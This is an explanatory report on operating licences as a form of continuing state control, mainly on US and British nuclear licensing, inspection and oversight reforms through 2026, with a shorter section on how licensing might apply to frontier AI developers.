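# Operating licences as continuing state control: nuclear power, telecommunications and frontier AI

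## What is an operating licence, and how does it differ from owning part of a company?

An operating licence is permission to carry on an activity that the law otherwise forbids. It lasts only while its holder, the licensee, meets its conditions. Governments license nuclear reactors, radio transmitters, banks, airlines and hospitals in this way. The licensee normally owns its plant and runs its own business, but it cannot lawfully operate without the state's continuing consent.

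Lawmakers have also proposed licensing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a 2023 framework from the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would require licences for advanced models. A state can also gain influence over a company by buying shares or putting a director on its board. This report examines which of these instruments lets a state see what a company is doing, make it change, and stop it when the activity is unsafe.

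### A prohibition, a permission and continuing duties

An operating licence is an agency's permission for a named holder to do something the law otherwise forbids. The legislature bans the activity for everyone and gives the agency the power to lift the ban for particular holders. The agency attaches duties to the permission, and these bind the holder for as long as it lasts. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the American law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) define a permit as an agency's grant of permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit, provided that a statute gives the agency this power (expressly or by implication), that the agency has discretion over its use, and that a court can review the decision. The label makes no difference, since the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the general US statute on how federal agencies take decisions, includes permits,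 certificates, registrations and charters in its definition of "license".

A licence gives an agency more control over a project later than an exemption does. Biber and Ruhl point out that an agency can ask a permit holder for information, examine the project more closely and set performance conditions, but it cannot single out one exempt project and bring it back under regulation. They also distinguish general permits, which an agency writes once for a whole class of activity, from specific permits, which cover one applicant's project. Activity under a general permit may go ahead unless the agency withdraws its approval, while an applicant must obtain a specific permit before starting.

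Nuclear operating licences are specific to each plant, so the regulator learns a great deal about each one. The process is expensive, and because much of the cost is fixed, it burdens small applicants most and favours firms that already hold a licence. Biber and Ruhl conclude that this individual treatment is worth its cost only where the possible harm or benefit is large. Smith similarly worried that overbroad AI rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies.

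The duties range widely. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), a draft safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines licence conditions as legally binding requirements specific to the licence. The subjects it lists for them include maintenance, emergency planning, ageing equipment, insurance, staffing and the plant's eventual dismantling. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence, and they apply from design through to decommissioning, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Legal framework of nuclear power*. Under the U.S. Code's *47 USC 303*, a radio licensee has the more mundane duty of keeping its tower painted and lit as the regulator prescribes, so that aircraft do not hit it.

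Licences also vary in length. The IAEA guide allows a licence to run for a fixed term, such as 10 or 40 years, for a single stage, such as construction, or indefinitely. If the licence expires or the regulator revokes it, the fuel and waste are still on the site, so the former operator should remain responsible for safety unless the regulator releases the operator from that duty.

### The six powers

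An operating licence can bring a regulator six powers:

- setting conditions: deciding what the licensee must do, or must not do, to keep its permission
- demanding information: making the licensee hand over data, test results and reports of accidents
- inspecting: sending the regulator's own staff to look, so that it need not rely on the licensee's word
- changing the conditions: adding or tightening duties after the licence has begun
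- ordering a stop: halting operation, usually until the regulator agrees to a restart, while the licence itself survives
- ending the licence: by revocation, by refusing to renew it, or by automatic termination, where the licence lapses under its own terms because the licensee missed a duty

A licensing regime may include only some of these six powers. The definition of "licensing" in the US National Archives text covers granting, conditioning, amending, suspending and revoking, but not entering premises or calling for records, so an agency must find those powers elsewhere in its statutes. The IAEA's *Handbook on Nuclear Law* (2010), written for countries drafting their own legislation, likewise suggests separate chapters for authorisation, inspection, enforcement and the responsibilities of licensees, and a country could enact one and neglect another. Some of the general permits that Biber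 and Ruhl describe involve almost no prior review, because the operator only has to notify the agency and can then proceed unless the agency moves to halt the activity. It is therefore unclear what a proposal for "AI licensing" would allow the state to do until one checks which of the six powers its text grants.

### Two founding statutes

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power in the United States to private companies, subject to licensing. Section 101 of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code, prohibits anyone in the country from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing, using, importing or exporting a nuclear facility "except under and in accordance with a license". These facilities are chiefly reactors and plants that produce material such as plutonium. It is therefore unlawful to run a reactor without a licence or in breach of one. Because the section also covers possession, a company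 that builds a reactor and leaves it idle still needs a licence to have it.

Section 103 (*42 USC 2133*) authorises the Commission (at first the Atomic Energy Commission, since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC) to issue commercial licences subject to whatever conditions it sets by rule or regulation. To get a licence, applicants must be equipped to observe the Commission's safety standards and must agree to observe them. They must also agree to give the Commission technical information about their activities.

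These conditions can change after a licence is issued, so a licensee in effect accepts future duties as well as current ones. Section 183 of the Act makes every licence subject to the Act's other provisions "now or hereafter in effect" and to all valid rules of the Commission. Section 187 allows the terms of any licence to be amended when Congress changes the Act or the Commission changes its rules.

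According to the U.S. Code, section 186 allows the Commission to revoke a licence for a material false statement in the application, for building or running the plant in a way the licence does not allow, or for breaking the Act or the Commission's regulations. Even if the licensee has done nothing wrong, the Commission can revoke the licence when a report, inspection or other source reveals conditions that would have justified refusing the original application.

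After revocation, the Act allows the Commission to take back the licensee's special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium) immediately. In cases that it finds to be of extreme importance to national defence or to public health and safety, the Commission can also enter the plant and operate it before going through the usual administrative procedures, though it must pay just compensation. Section 188 lets it keep a plant running after revocation if public convenience and necessity require this, so removing the operator does not necessarily shut down the reactor.

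The Communications Act of 1934 applies the same legal form to radio. Nobody may transmit without a licence, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which the Act created, grants one if it finds that this will serve what the U.S. Code calls "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Radio posed a problem that reactors did not, because the valuable asset was the channel, which no company had built. Section 301 (*License for radio communication or transmission of energy*, U.S. Code, 2020) allows private parties the use of channels for limited periods, "but not the ownership thereof", and rules out any right beyond the terms of the licence.

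Before the FCC can grant a station licence, Section 304 also requires the applicant to waive any claim to a frequency, or to the spectrum, that rests on earlier use, according to the U.S. Code. Without this waiver, a station that had broadcast on one wavelength for years might argue that it had gained something like a property right, which the government would have to respect or buy out. A congressional resolution from before the Radio Act of 1927 required a written waiver, and the 1927 Act contained the same denial of ownership, as the older edition of the U.S. Code records. Under a 1912 law, the President could close licensed radio stations in time of war, public peril or disaster, with compensation, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

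### Licences, contracts and shares

A one-off permit, such as permission to demolish a building, also rests on a statute, but it has largely no further effect once the holder has finished the work. A contract rests on the agreement of both sides, so the state can demand only what the company accepted when it signed. A general rule backed by fines rests on a statute and binds everyone alike, but nobody needs the state's consent to begin. A regulator can punish a breach of the rule, but there is no permission for it to withdraw.

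Ownership gives a state influence from inside the company. An equity stake is a holding of shares, and the influence it gives depends on its size and on the votes the shares carry under company law and the company's charter. A board seat gives a director one vote among those who oversee management, and the director must normally cast it in the company's interests. A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto specific corporate decisions, such as a sale of the business, under the charter or agreement that lists them.

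An operating licence has force because the law bans operating without one, and it binds the company whoever owns it. State ownership and state licensing are separate decisions, and a government can choose either without the other. The Tennessee Valley Authority belongs to the US federal government but still needs NRC licences for its reactors, as a private utility would. Congress made the opposite choice for radio in section 305 of the Communications Act, which exempts stations that the United States owns and operates from the licence requirement.

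A licence can also let a regulator control changes in ownership. Under section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act, no one may transfer a nuclear licence, even indirectly through a change in who controls it, without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can therefore block a takeover without owning any shares. But it has less freedom in how it decides than a shareholder, who can generally vote without giving reasons. Under section 189, the NRC must offer a hearing to anyone whose interest may be affected when it grants, suspends, revokes or amends a licence.

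### Frontier AI in outline

Smith divides the making of a frontier AI model into acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. The hardware sits in a data centre, a building that houses thousands of specialised chips with their power supply and cooling. A model starts as a structure of random numbers. During training, the chips process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. The final numbers are the model weights. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Running the model to answer a request or carry out a task is called inference, which for the largest models also happens mainly in data centres.

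Different companies may control these stages. Some developers own their chips, but many rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, or partner with them. When Smith was writing in January 2024, Microsoft provided the hardware OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Smith suggested that Microsoft could hold a licence for the data centre, while OpenAI would need one licence to train a model and another to release it. Licensing only the release would come too late to prevent some dangers, because a competing country could steal the model from a badly secured data centre soon after training.

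A developer can release a model through a website and keep the weights private. The developer is then still the operator, and a regulator can inspect it and order it to stop. Or the developer can publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone can then download and modify them, and a licence that binds the original developer gives the regulator no control over the copies.

An AI licensing law would also start closer to the nuclear statute than to the radio one. Developers and cloud companies buy their own chips and pay for their own training runs, so the state would be restricting the use of private assets and could not simply declare that nobody owns them, as Congress did with the airwaves. The law would have to specify who the licensee is. Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem when several licensees share equipment that matters for safety, and the IAEA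 guide recommends arrangements that identify each licensee's responsibilities. A statute could put duties on both the developer and the owner of the data centre, whereas shares in one would carry no vote in the other.

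## What conditions does a nuclear operating licence impose, and how can they be changed?

The NRC adds some duties to individual plants' licences and others to all licences at once. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can also attach conditions, but it mostly uses this power to make operators justify the limits they set themselves.

### The layers of a US licence

The licence itself is a short document that names the company and the site, caps the reactor's thermal power, gives an expiry date and lists any conditions specific to that plant.

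Most of the operating detail is in the technical specifications, a much longer attachment with the same legal force. Under section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), the applicant drafts them from its safety analysis, a study of how the plant would behave in a set of assumed accidents, and the NRC can add more. According to an NRC explanation of the system, if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that becomes the limit in the licence.

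The specifications include safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactivity. A licensee that exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down and cannot restart it until the Commission agrees. The specifications also include limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum equipment that must be working while the reactor runs. Surveillance requirements oblige the licensee to keep testing that equipment, and administrative controls cover management, procedures and records.

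The last layer of conditions is the same for every plant. Section 50.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes almost all of its own paragraphs "conditions in every nuclear power reactor operating license". These cover matters such as control-room staffing, insurance, and emergency and security plans. The NRC can therefore change all operating licences in the country by amending this section, without reopening each licence.

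Section 50.54 allows operators to depart from a licence condition in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and they can see no adequate action that the licence permits. A senior licensed operator must approve the departure first.

### One broken diesel generator

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a plant needs electricity for its cooling pumps even when it is shut down. If the grid fails, diesel generators supply the power. Reactors commonly have two generators, each able to run a full set of safety equipment. In a 1980 letter to reactor owners, the NRC explained that limiting conditions generally require all such duplicate equipment to be operable, so that the plant can withstand a single failure. If one generator is out of service, the plant still has backup power but could lose it with one more fault.

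The licence therefore allows the plant to run in this weakened state for a limited time. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) are a template for one common family of reactors. With one generator out of service and everything else working, the licensee faces this timetable:

| Time since the generator became inoperable | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, then every 8 hours | Check that the connections to the grid are sound |
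| 24 hours | Test the other generator, or establish that it does not have the same fault |
| 72 hours | Have the broken generator working again |
| 78 hours | If it is still broken, have the reactor in hot standby: chain reaction stopped, coolant still hot |
| 108 hours | Have the reactor in cold shutdown: coolant below about 93°C |

In the template, the last two deadlines are 6 hours and 36 hours, both counted from when the repair time runs out. If both generators fail, the licensee has two hours to restore one before the same shutdown deadlines begin.

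This duty applies without any decision by the NRC. Section 50.36 requires the licensee to shut down the reactor, or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit, until it can meet the condition again. A company that kept operating past the deadline would breach its licence even if the NRC had issued no order and did not yet know about the fault. Once the generator works, the company can restart without asking the NRC for permission.

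A licensee that needs more repair time than its licence allows must ask the NRC to amend the licence or temporarily not enforce the limit. Some plants have obtained a 14-day repair time this way, on condition that they keep an additional power source available.

The generator is an easy case for a self-executing rule because a test shows whether it starts and carries its load, and engineers know which reactor state is safer and how long it takes to reach it. But the time limit starts to run only when the licensee recognises that the generator is inoperable, which is one reason the NRC also needs inspectors.

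### What a licensee may change alone

A licensee makes too many small changes to a plant each year for the regulator to review them all in advance. Section 50.59, part of the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, lets the licensee alter the plant or its procedures without permission if the change does not affect the technical specifications and passes eight tests. For example, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, create the possibility of a new type of accident, or depart from the approved method of safety analysis. The licensee applies these tests itself, keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

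The company could usually replace a pump with an equivalent model without a licence amendment. It would need an amendment to extend the generator's repair time from 72 hours to 14 days, because the 72-hour limit is in the technical specifications.

To amend its licence, a licensee applies to the NRC, which publishes a notice. The public can then comment or request a hearing. The NRC's notice of 14 April (NRC, 2026) covered a month's worth of amendments, with comments due by 14 May and hearing requests by 15 June. If the NRC finds that an amendment involves no significant hazards, it can put the amendment into effect before holding any hearing.

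### What the regulator must show

The NRC faces a stricter test when it wants to impose changes on a plant that already has a licence, which it calls backfitting. The definition in the eCFR's *Backfitting*, section 50.109, covers changes to a plant's equipment and design and to the procedures or organisation needed to run it. It also covers changes that result from NRC staff reinterpreting an existing rule, so the regulator cannot use reinterpretation to avoid the test.

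To impose a backfit, the NRC must show in a documented analysis that it would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public or of national security, and that the increase justifies the costs at that plant. The NRC weighs factors including the change in accident risk, the radiation dose to workers and the cost of keeping the reactor idle during the work.

The NRC need not pass the cost test when a change is needed to bring a plant into compliance with its existing licence or to ensure adequate protection of the public, the basic safety standard in the Atomic Energy Act. It can also redefine what level of protection counts as adequate. If a plant needs a change to reach that level, the NRC must require it, whatever the cost. In an urgent case, it can act first and write up its reasons later.

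The exception for adequate protection has its present form because of a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because its text could be read as letting the NRC weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection requires. The court held that the Act does not allow this. The NRC issued a corrected rule in 1988.

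No regulation gives a number for adequate protection, and the commissioners decide case by case what it requires. Their decision determines whether a measure is compulsory regardless of cost or can be required only if its benefits justify its cost.

### The orders after September 2001 and after Fukushima

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC first sent advisories to its licensees, then made the new security measures binding by ordering changes to the licences of all operating power reactors on 25 February 2002. Further orders in 2003 covered guards' training and working hours and the size of the attack a plant must be able to repel. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses* of 23 May 2002, for example, covered reactors in decommissioning. It changed every licence on an attached list with immediate effect and overrode any regulation or licence term to the contrary. Licensees had to start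 complying at once and finish by 22 November, and asking for a hearing did not suspend the order.

In the same order, the NRC acknowledged that the steps licensees had already taken in response to the advisories were adequate. It required them anyway, so that protection would be consistent across sites and would last until the Commission decided otherwise. The order turned advice that companies could have dropped later into a condition of their licences.

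Licensees had 20 days to object that a measure was impossible or unnecessary at their site, or that it would make the plant less safe, and the NRC could relax the terms for good cause. The requirements were in an attachment that the NRC kept secret for security reasons. The secrecy was probably unavoidable, but it prevented outsiders from judging whether the new conditions were any good. *In the Matter of All Power Reactor Licensees and Research Reactor Licensees* (2010), an NRC order on the transport of spent fuel, still used nearly identical wording.

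The March 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan exposed a different gap. Limiting conditions of the kind that govern diesel generators assume that duplicate machines will mostly fail one at a time, and the flood disabled nearly all of the site's generators at once. Three reactor cores melted. On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders to US plants:

- All plants had to be able to keep fuel cool for an indefinite period after losing normal and backup AC power, at every reactor on the site simultaneously, using portable pumps and generators and then supplies from elsewhere.
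- Boiling water reactors of the two designs with relatively small containments had to have reliable vents to relieve pressure.
- All plants had to install better instruments to measure the water level in their spent fuel pools.

The Commission based the orders on cooling and vents on adequate protection, so neither had to pass the cost test. It exempted the order on pool instruments from the backfit rule, without treating the instruments as necessary for adequate protection. Plants had to comply with the original orders by the end of 2016 at the latest, but the NRC later replaced the vent order with a stricter one that gave plants more time.

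The cost test did stop another proposal. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended fitting the vents with filters, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release steam after fuel had melted. The calculated benefits did not cover the cost, so the staff relied on benefits that were harder to quantify, such as an additional barrier. The Commission declined to order filters in 2013 and ended work on a possible rule in 2015. Whether the Commission was right depends largely on how much one trusts probability estimates for accidents that have almost never happened.

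Congress can change a licence too. A 2005 statute required backup power for the warning sirens at any nuclear plant with more than 15 million people living within 50 miles, which included Indian Point, north of New York City. The NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License to Require Backup Power* (2006) turned the statute's one sentence into detailed conditions, requiring batteries that could keep the sirens on standby for 24 hours and then sound them for 15 minutes. The owner, Entergy, consented and waived its right to a hearing.

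### The British conditions

Under Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without a nuclear site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must attach the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and it can add or vary conditions at any time. Many of ONR's 36 standard conditions require the licensee to make and follow "adequate arrangements" for matters such as maintenance or training, but let the licensee decide what those arrangements contain.

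Condition 23 requires a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that an operation is safe. The licensee must use it to identify the limits the plant must stay within. A British site therefore also has fixed numbers for temperatures, pressures and working equipment, but they come from the licensee's own safety case. The licensee must keep the case up to date and, under Condition 15, review it periodically, with a major review normally every ten years.

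British law puts the burden of proof on the licensee. General health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which in practice means that a licensee must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the United States, the regulator must show that a new measure is worth its cost if it goes beyond adequate protection.

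ONR controls important steps through hold points, where work must stop until ONR agrees that it can continue. It can set them during construction, commissioning, major modifications and decommissioning. Condition 30 requires periodic shutdowns for inspection and maintenance, and ONR can specify that the reactor may not restart without its consent. A separate condition lets ONR direct a shutdown. If the licensee's case at a hold point does not persuade ONR, it withholds consent and the plant stays idle, and it does not have to prove that the plant is dangerous.

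Hunterston B in Scotland shows how this works. In March 2018 the operator, EDF Energy, shut down one of the station's two reactors to inspect its graphite core, the stack of bricks through which the fuel channels run. It found about 370 cracked bricks, more than the 350 that its safety case allowed. To restart the reactor, EDF had to prepare a new safety case for a higher number and persuade ONR to accept it. ONR did not need a shutdown order to keep the reactor idle for the more than two years before August 2020, when it gave permission for about six months of operation.

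### Fixed limits and safety cases

A prescriptive condition, such as the 72-hour repair limit, specifies exactly what the licensee must do, while a goal-setting condition specifies a result and lets the licensee choose how to achieve it. Prescriptive conditions are easy for staff to follow, even on a night shift, and easy for inspectors to check, and they leave the licensee little room to dispute a breach. They also protect the licensee, which knows in advance what will satisfy the regulator.

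The drawback is that someone must already understand the technology well enough to choose the number. Rules written for water-cooled reactors fit other designs badly, so their developers have to apply for exemptions. A company may also come to assume that complying with the rules is enough to be safe, although the rules cover only failures foreseen when they were written.

Goal-setting conditions suit unfamiliar designs better, because the operator, who knows the plant best, has to explain why it is safe. They also demand more of the operator, which needs enough skill and honesty to look for faults in its own argument, and of the regulator, which needs staff who can tell a good argument from one that is only well presented. Small companies may struggle to write such an argument at all.

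A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A nuclear operator with a good record could make the same mistake.

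The two approaches overlap in practice. American technical specifications come from the applicant's own analysis, and a British safety case produces limits that operators must obey. A regulator can ask for a safety argument when little is known and set a numerical limit once experience supports one.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now rewriting many of these rules. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, according to Power Magazine. Critics worry about political pressure on the regulator, but the proposals could also affect licence conditions.

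The largest appeared on 1 July 2026. The NRC (2026) called it the most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that officials estimated savings of up to $1.86 billion for the agency and the industry. Under section 50.59, licensees could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. They could also change some analysis methods without the NRC review now required, if they had an acceptable programme for checking those methods. More decisions would stay with the company, so safety would depend more on the quality of its risk models.

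The same proposal would lengthen licence renewals from 20 years to 40. A reactor with a 40-year initial licence now needs two renewals to operate for 80 years, and would need only one under the proposal. The NRC could still inspect the reactor, issue orders and revoke the licence between renewals, but it would lose one opportunity to make the licensee justify continued operation. The proposal also sets thresholds for design changes that the NRC initiates under newer licensing routes.

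A second package followed in September. It aims, among other things, to update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities, the subject of the backfit rule (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). It would also cut routine reporting and revise the rules for reporting non-emergency events. Less reporting could free staff for more useful work, but the NRC might also lose early signs of trouble.

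Neither package was in force at the start of September 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed expected dates of 26 February 2027 for the July rule and 31 March 2027 for the September one. According to gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026), the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the executive order in October 2026. The rule lets applicants use test data from Energy and War Department demonstration reactors, but the NRC still evaluates each commercial project independently.

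The NRC is also reviewing some of the measures that followed the 2001 attacks. In December 2025 it proposed expiry dates for several rules it considered obsolete, including one on aircraft impacts, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. In June 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its security requirements, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance expected the revision to become final in January 2027.

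Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules for new reactors that the NRC published in final form on 30 March 2026, keeps the same basic structure. Under the eCFR's *Specific terms and conditions of licenses*, Part 53 licences remain subject to the Atomic Energy Act and to the Commission's rules and orders. They also still contain limiting conditions for operation. The NRC cannot use a new backfit rule to bring cost into decisions about adequate protection, because the 1987 ruling rests on the Act itself. Only Congress, or a court that reads the Act differently, could make that change.

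## How do inspectors find out whether a nuclear plant is meeting its licence?

The NRC stations resident inspectors year-round at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. Specialists from its regional offices join them to examine subjects such as engineering, radiation protection and security. Inspectors can check only a small part of what a plant does, so the NRC also relies on reports from the company and complaints from its workers.

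### A resident inspector's week

Resident inspection began as a trial in 1974. The NRC had 20 resident inspectors in 1978, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 it expanded the scheme to every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC now assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three reactors.

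Resident inspectors spend much of the week finding out what state the plant is in. Under the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), they walk through the control room looking for alarms and unexpected readings. They check whether any equipment is under a repair deadline, such as the 72-hour limit for a diesel generator, and whether the company is meeting it. They read the operators' logs several times a week. They also sit in on planning meetings and tour the plant, looking for leaks, corrosion, fire hazards and staff who seem too tired to work safely. If a question will take more than about half an hour, the resident switches to a formal inspection procedure.

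Resident and visiting inspectors must together spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, at weekends or on holidays, and should avoid a predictable pattern. That minimum covers less than 1% of such hours in a year, so a plant can run through most nights with no inspector present.

Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, in FindLaw's copy, requires the licensee to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", though they still have to pass the plant's security and radiation checks. The company must provide an office with visual and acoustic privacy, according to an older copy from the NRC, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. By contrast, outside evaluators inside AI companies have so far depended on the companies' agreement for access.

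### Keeping inspectors independent

Resident inspectors usually live near the plant and deal with the same plant managers for years. The NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors, according to an NRC background note (2022). Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, an NRC manager should watch each inspector at work at least once a year and must record the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. Resident inspectors must spend a week each year inspecting another site. The rules cover both favouritism and hostility towards a company.

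In September 2025 the Commission raised the limit on a resident inspector's stay at one site from seven years to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). A longer stay gives an inspector more time to learn the plant, but also to grow close to the people who run it.

The NRC does not always meet its own standards. For 2025 it gave itself the lowest rating, red, for completing baseline inspections (the minimum set for every plant) and for sending resident inspectors to other sites. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) attributed both results to the federal government shutdown late that year. Seven resident inspector offices were also less than 90% staffed, although this was an improvement on earlier years.

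### Reports, sworn answers and complaints

Companies must report many problems themselves. Section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations gives them one hour to notify the agency after declaring an emergency, four hours after events such as an unplanned reactor shutdown, and eight hours after others, such as the loss of a safety function. Section 50.73 generally requires a written report within 60 days that includes the cause and the planned correction.

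The NRC can also demand information under section 50.54(f). The licensee must answer in writing, under oath or affirmation, so that the NRC can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC must first show that the likely safety value of the answer justifies the burden, unless it is checking compliance with the existing licence. On 12 March 2012, the day it issued its post-Fukushima orders, it used this power to make operators reassess their earthquake and flood hazards. This gave it information about each site that it could use to decide on further requirements.

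Workers may know about a fault long before an inspector does. Section 50.7 forbids licensees and their contractors from punishing an employee who raises a safety concern, and the NRC can fine a company that does so. The employee can also complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, objected that the company was routinely moving the whole reactor core into the spent fuel pool during refuelling, contrary to its licensing documents. NRC staff had known of the practice but had not recognised that it was a breach.

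The NRC charges companies by the hour for inspections and collects an annual fee for each reactor. These and other fees cover most of its budget. But the NRC hires the inspectors and decides what they examine, so a company cannot replace an inspector whose findings it dislikes.

### How a fault gets its colour

Since 2000 the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to turn all this information into a judgement on each plant. It replaced a rating system that critics found inconsistent and highly subjective, according to King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. The process divides safety into seven areas, or "cornerstones":

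- preventing events that could start an accident
- keeping safety systems ready
- maintaining the barriers that hold in radioactivity
- emergency preparedness
- radiation protection for workers
- radiation protection for the public
- security

The evidence comes partly from performance indicators, statistics that companies send to the NRC every quarter. One counts unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly a year's running. The indicator is green up to three shutdowns, white above three, yellow above six and red above 25. Companies report voluntarily, but their figures must be complete and accurate, and inspectors check samples against plant records.

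The rest comes from inspection findings. The inspector has to establish that the company failed to meet a requirement or standard, and that it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. The company must correct minor failures, but the NRC normally leaves them out of its public reports. For anything more serious, it carries out a significance determination, which estimates how much the failure mattered. In reactor safety, the colour depends on how much the failure added to the yearly probability of core damage, meaning that the fuel overheats and is badly damaged:

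| Colour | Added yearly probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose technicians fit the wrong bearing in a diesel generator. The machine passes its short monthly test but would seize after a few hours of real use, and 73 days pass before a longer test exposes the fault. In a computer model of the plant, the yearly probability of core damage is 2 in 100,000 with the generator working and 8 in 100,000 without it. The difference is 6 in 100,000, but the fault lasted only a fifth of a year, so it added 1.2 in 100,000, which makes the finding yellow.

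If the fault had lasted half as long, the result would have been 0.6 in 100,000, which is rated white. The company therefore has a reason to argue that the fault began later or that operators could have repaired the generator in time. It can make its case to the NRC at a meeting or in writing before the colour becomes final.

Security, radiation protection and emergency planning have no comparable calculation. The NRC assigns colours in these areas using decision charts that rely more on agreed judgements about which failures are serious.

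### The action matrix

The action matrix links the colours to the NRC's response. In simplified form it works like this:

| Plant's results | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| All green | Baseline inspections only |
| One or two white results in a cornerstone | An extra inspection of whether the company has found and fixed the causes |
| Three white results in one cornerstone, or one yellow | A larger inspection, including the NRC's own check on how far the problem extends |
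| One red, several yellow, or serious problems that persist or spread | A review of the whole plant by a large team, with possible orders |
| Unacceptable overall performance | The plant may not operate, and the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke the licence |

The yellow generator finding would put its plant in the third row. The company knows this in advance, and the NRC does not have to argue each time about whether a problem deserves more attention. NRC managers can depart from the matrix, but they must record why. The last row has no numerical trigger, so the NRC must judge that it no longer has reasonable assurance that the company can run the plant safely.

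### The inspection cuts of 2026

On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved the largest change to this system since it began. King's proposal cut baseline inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Inspection hours fell by 56% for emergency preparedness and 48% for security. The NRC kept the resident inspectors, who will take over some work from regional specialists.

The Commission cut engineering inspections, which look for hidden design faults, by more than its staff had asked. These inspections had averaged 280 hours a year, and King proposed 175. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the decision to hold the 175-hour inspection only once every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year. The staff's list of drawbacks included the risk of missing some design faults.

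The Commission also raised the threshold for recording a finding. A fault must now generally have had an actual effect, such as causing a shutdown or disabling a safety system. A weakness that might have caused a shutdown but did not will usually count as minor. The company must still correct it, but outsiders will see fewer early warnings. At least one NRC employee formally disagreed with this change, and the NRC has not published the reasons.

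In April the NRC approved a security inspection programme that needs about half the resources of the previous one, according to the agency's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Companies will now run the mock attacks that test their guards, which the NRC had run itself since 1991 (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026), so they will have more control over the tests.

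### How well does the system detect decline?

The NRC justified the cuts by pointing to better performance. King reported that unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their level in the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. Events that significantly raised the chance of core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. The average yearly number of findings worse than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before.

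Shutdowns are easy to count, so that improvement is probably real. The fall in serious findings is harder to interpret. King attributed part of it to changed security thresholds, and much of it to new equipment that makes any given failure less dangerous. A plant that has added portable generators could make the same maintenance mistake as before and receive a less serious colour rating. The fall could therefore reflect safer plants without any improvement in maintenance.

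The number of findings also depends on how much the NRC inspects. Green findings reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic restricted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. If they fall after 2026, it will be hard to tell whether plants have improved or the NRC is recording fewer findings because it inspects less. The Commission has asked for a review by December 2028 and can restore inspections if safety declines significantly, but it would have to detect that decline with the smaller inspection programme.

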